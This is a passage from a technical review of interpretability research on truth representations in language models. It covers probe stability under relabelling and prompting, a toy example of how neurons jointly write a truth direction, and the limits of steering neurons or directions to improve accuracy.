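A statement can also be neither true nor false in the real world. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used two types of these statements, claims about invented things that could not have appeared in any model's training data and claims from well-known fiction. They trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then moved one type into the "true" group and retrained it. If the probe no longer classified the same statements as true, they counted its judgements as unstable. Moving the claims about invented things changed up to 40% of judgements, while moving the claims from fiction changed at most 8.2%.

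A revised version, retitled *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, covers 21 models instead of 16 and reports much smaller effects. The median share of true statements that the probe stopped classifying as true was below 2% for city locations, below 4% for medical uses of drugs and below 8% for word definitions. The earlier 40% was a maximum, which explains part of the difference.

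Prompting had a much larger effect. Dies and colleagues put 100 statements of one type before each question and asked the model whether a real statement was true, false or neither. After statements about invented places, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", the median model withdrew 51% to 53% of its correct judgements about cities. The figure was 17% to 27% after fictional statements.

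The relabelling experiment moves only the probe's boundary and leaves the model's activity unchanged, while the prompt experiment changes the activity itself. A stable probe therefore doesn't mean that the model's judgements are stable. Nobody seems to have repeated a search for truth neurons with different definitions of truth to see whether it finds the same neurons.

The truth label can also coincide with a second property, whether the answer is the one the prompt calls for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compared probes trained only on cases where the two coincided with probes trained on a mixture of cases. In one task, across four model families, the cosine similarity between the two probe directions fell from 0.77–0.99 in early layers to 0.53–0.59 in the last layer. The truth-neuron search uses only prompts where the two properties coincide, since it always asks for the correct option.

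Models may not represent truth and falsehood as opposites. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained separate probes for "is true" and "is false" in 16 models. The two directions weren't exact opposites, and they were less opposed with the type of probe that generalised better. If models don't represent the two as opposites, there is even less reason to expect truth neurons and H-neurons to be two halves of one mechanism.

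### From neurons to a direction

The link between neurons and directions follows from what neuron j adds to the residual stream, z_j w_j (its activation times its output vector). If d is a truth direction of length 1, the neuron moves the stream along d by

z_j (w_j · d),

and the whole layer moves it by the sum over its n neurons:

z_1 (w_1 · d) + z_2 (w_2 · d) + … + z_n (w_n · d).

The number w_j · d is fixed after training, so each neuron always pushes along d in proportion to its activation. (Gemma 2 rescales the layer's output before adding it to the stream, so there the formula needs an extra factor.)

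The sum can separate true from false when no single neuron does. Here, w · d is 0.5 for neuron 1 and −0.5 for neuron 2:

| Statement | Activation of neuron 1 | Activation of neuron 2 | Neuron 1 moves the stream by | Neuron 2 moves the stream by | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia (true) | 6 | 5 | 3.0 | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia (false) | 5 | 6 | 2.5 | −3.0 | −0.5 |
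| Insulin lowers blood sugar (true) | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Insulin raises blood sugar (false) | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

Both neurons respond mainly to geography. Neuron 1 moves by 2.5 on the false statement about Sydney but only 1.0 on the true one about insulin, so no cut-off on its movement classifies all four statements correctly. Neuron 2 has the same problem, and each neuron has an AUROC of 0.75. When the two movements are added, the responses to geography cancel, and the total separates the true statements from the false ones perfectly.

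If a researcher suppressed neuron 2, all four totals would be positive, and a later layer that used zero as its cut-off would classify every statement as true. Neuron 2 is therefore important for truth in this toy model, but calling either neuron a truth neuron would be misleading.

### Reading a direction without writing to it

A neuron can also matter for truth even when w_j · d is zero, because it may respond to the truth direction without adding to it. If a_j is the vector that gives the neuron's gate value, moving by c along d changes that value by c (a_j · d), ignoring normalisation.

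Suppose a_j · d is 2, the up value is always 2, and the stream's component along d is +0.5 after a true statement and −0.5 after a false one. The truth signal then contributes +1 or −1 to the gate. If nothing else affects the gate, the activation is 1.46 after the true statement and −0.54 after the false one. The neuron's output vector might point towards the word "True", at right angles to d. The neuron would then detect truth well and change the model's answer, but by the formula above it would contribute nothing to building the truth direction.

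The searches for truth neurons and H-neurons can both pick up such neurons, because neither checks whether a neuron writes along d. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), a study of how to erase knowledge from models, computes both the direction that most activates a group of neurons and the direction the group writes to. Researchers could do the same for truth neurons.

Vicidomini's experiments show that output perpendicular to the truth direction can affect how easily truth can be read in later layers. Vicidomini first removed only the part of the output along the truth direction from feed-forward layers just after the point where truth is easiest to read. This made truth slightly easier to read in 17 of 18 tests, by 0.014 AUROC on average, while removing a random direction had no effect. Removing everything except the part along the truth direction made truth harder to read in later layers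 in three of six models, by 0.021 to 0.033. Later layers apparently turn some of the perpendicular output back into a truth signal.

### Do truth neurons write along a truth direction?

In *Truth Neurons*, Li and colleagues don't test what neurons add to what probes and truth directions show. They only compare the layers where they found truth neurons with the layers where earlier work found truth representations.

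Vicidomini comes closest to the calculation, using the same formula in matrix form. Multiplying a layer's output vectors by the truth direction gives w_j · d for every neuron. But the study reports totals across each layer's neurons and does not identify which neurons contribute most.

Those totals suggest that truth-related changes come more from neurons' up values than from their gates. Vicidomini replaced either the up values or the gates in the three layers after the peak with their averages over each pair of true and false statements. Averaging the up values raised the AUROC by 0.064 to 0.123 in seven models, and averaging the gates raised it by 0.008 to 0.113. A study that records only gate values could therefore miss much of neurons' effect on the truth direction.

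Liu and colleagues looked at the output vectors of neurons whose activations picked out correct answers. The words these vectors promote most had no apparent connection with truth, and the vectors didn't cluster on a two-dimensional map. This is weak evidence against a shared direction, because two neurons that write in opposite directions could both contribute to it, and a small shared component would be hard to see among thousands of dimensions.

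A direct test would be easy to run in Llama-3.1-8B. Its residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between a random vector and d would typically be about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The largest among 14,336 random vectors, one for each neuron in a layer, would be about 0.06. If the output vectors of several of the 37 truth neurons had cosines above 0.1, the result would be hard to attribute to chance. A good control would still use real neurons from the same layers with equally long output vectors, and the test would have to exclude any attention units.

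The direction must be fitted on the stream before the layer being studied. Otherwise the neurons' own output helps determine the direction and will seem to point along it. When Vicidomini fitted the direction after one layer of Llama-3.2-3B, that layer's feed-forward output appeared to push true statements 0.49 standard deviations towards the true side, relative to false ones. With the direction fitted before the layer, the same output pushed them 1.43 standard deviations the other way.

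The test should also cover both the end of a statement, where researchers usually find truth directions, and the point where the model is about to answer "A" or "B", where Li and colleagues found their neurons. At the answer point, the neurons might follow the direction for the correct letter and be unrelated to the direction for true statements.

### What neurons add

Neurons help most clearly with tracing a mechanism. A probe can show that the residual stream contains information about truth, but not which parts of the model put it there. A neuron has known reading and output vectors, so researchers can trace what activates it and what uses its output, as Arora and colleagues did for state capitals. Nobody seems to have done this yet for the published truth neurons.

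Neurons also offer an exact place to intervene, but suppressing one can move the residual stream mostly in directions other than the truth direction d. Suppressing neuron j moves the stream by −z_j w_j. If w_j has a cosine of 0.1 with d, each unit of movement along d comes with about 10 units orthogonal to it. Shifting the stream along d itself avoids the movement in other directions.

Neither steering neurons nor steering along directions reliably makes a model more accurate. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, steering the top neurons didn't reduce false answers, and neither did steering along the strongest overall pattern separating false from correct answers or along a difference of averages. When Ying and colleagues shifted Llama-3.1-8B along directions specific to one kind of truth, the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one rose by only about 5%. Shifting it along the general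 direction lowered those odds by about 7%. The neurons that work across the most subjects may likewise not be the most useful for making a model more accurate.

Researchers who look for neurons don't have to choose a direction, which is an advantage because truth directions change so much with the layer, the prompt and the method. But they still have to choose questions, labels and a threshold or penalty, and the list of neurons they find changes when they repeat the search. Cavus and colleagues describe the neurons they found as a sparse projection of a larger correlated structure, and a truth direction may be a simpler description of that structure.

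Neurons offer a small advantage for detection at best. In NeuroActiSep, they only slightly outperformed probes of the residual stream in most comparisons. This is despite a layer having more neurons than the stream has dimensions, which means the neurons could hold information that the stream loses.

Truth directions also don't show that truth neurons are subject-independent. One set of neurons could move the stream along d for geography and an entirely separate set could do so for medicine. A probe that reads d would then work in both subjects even though each neuron worked in only one. So the poor transfer that Vaddi and Vaddi found with neurons is compatible with a truth direction that holds across many subjects.
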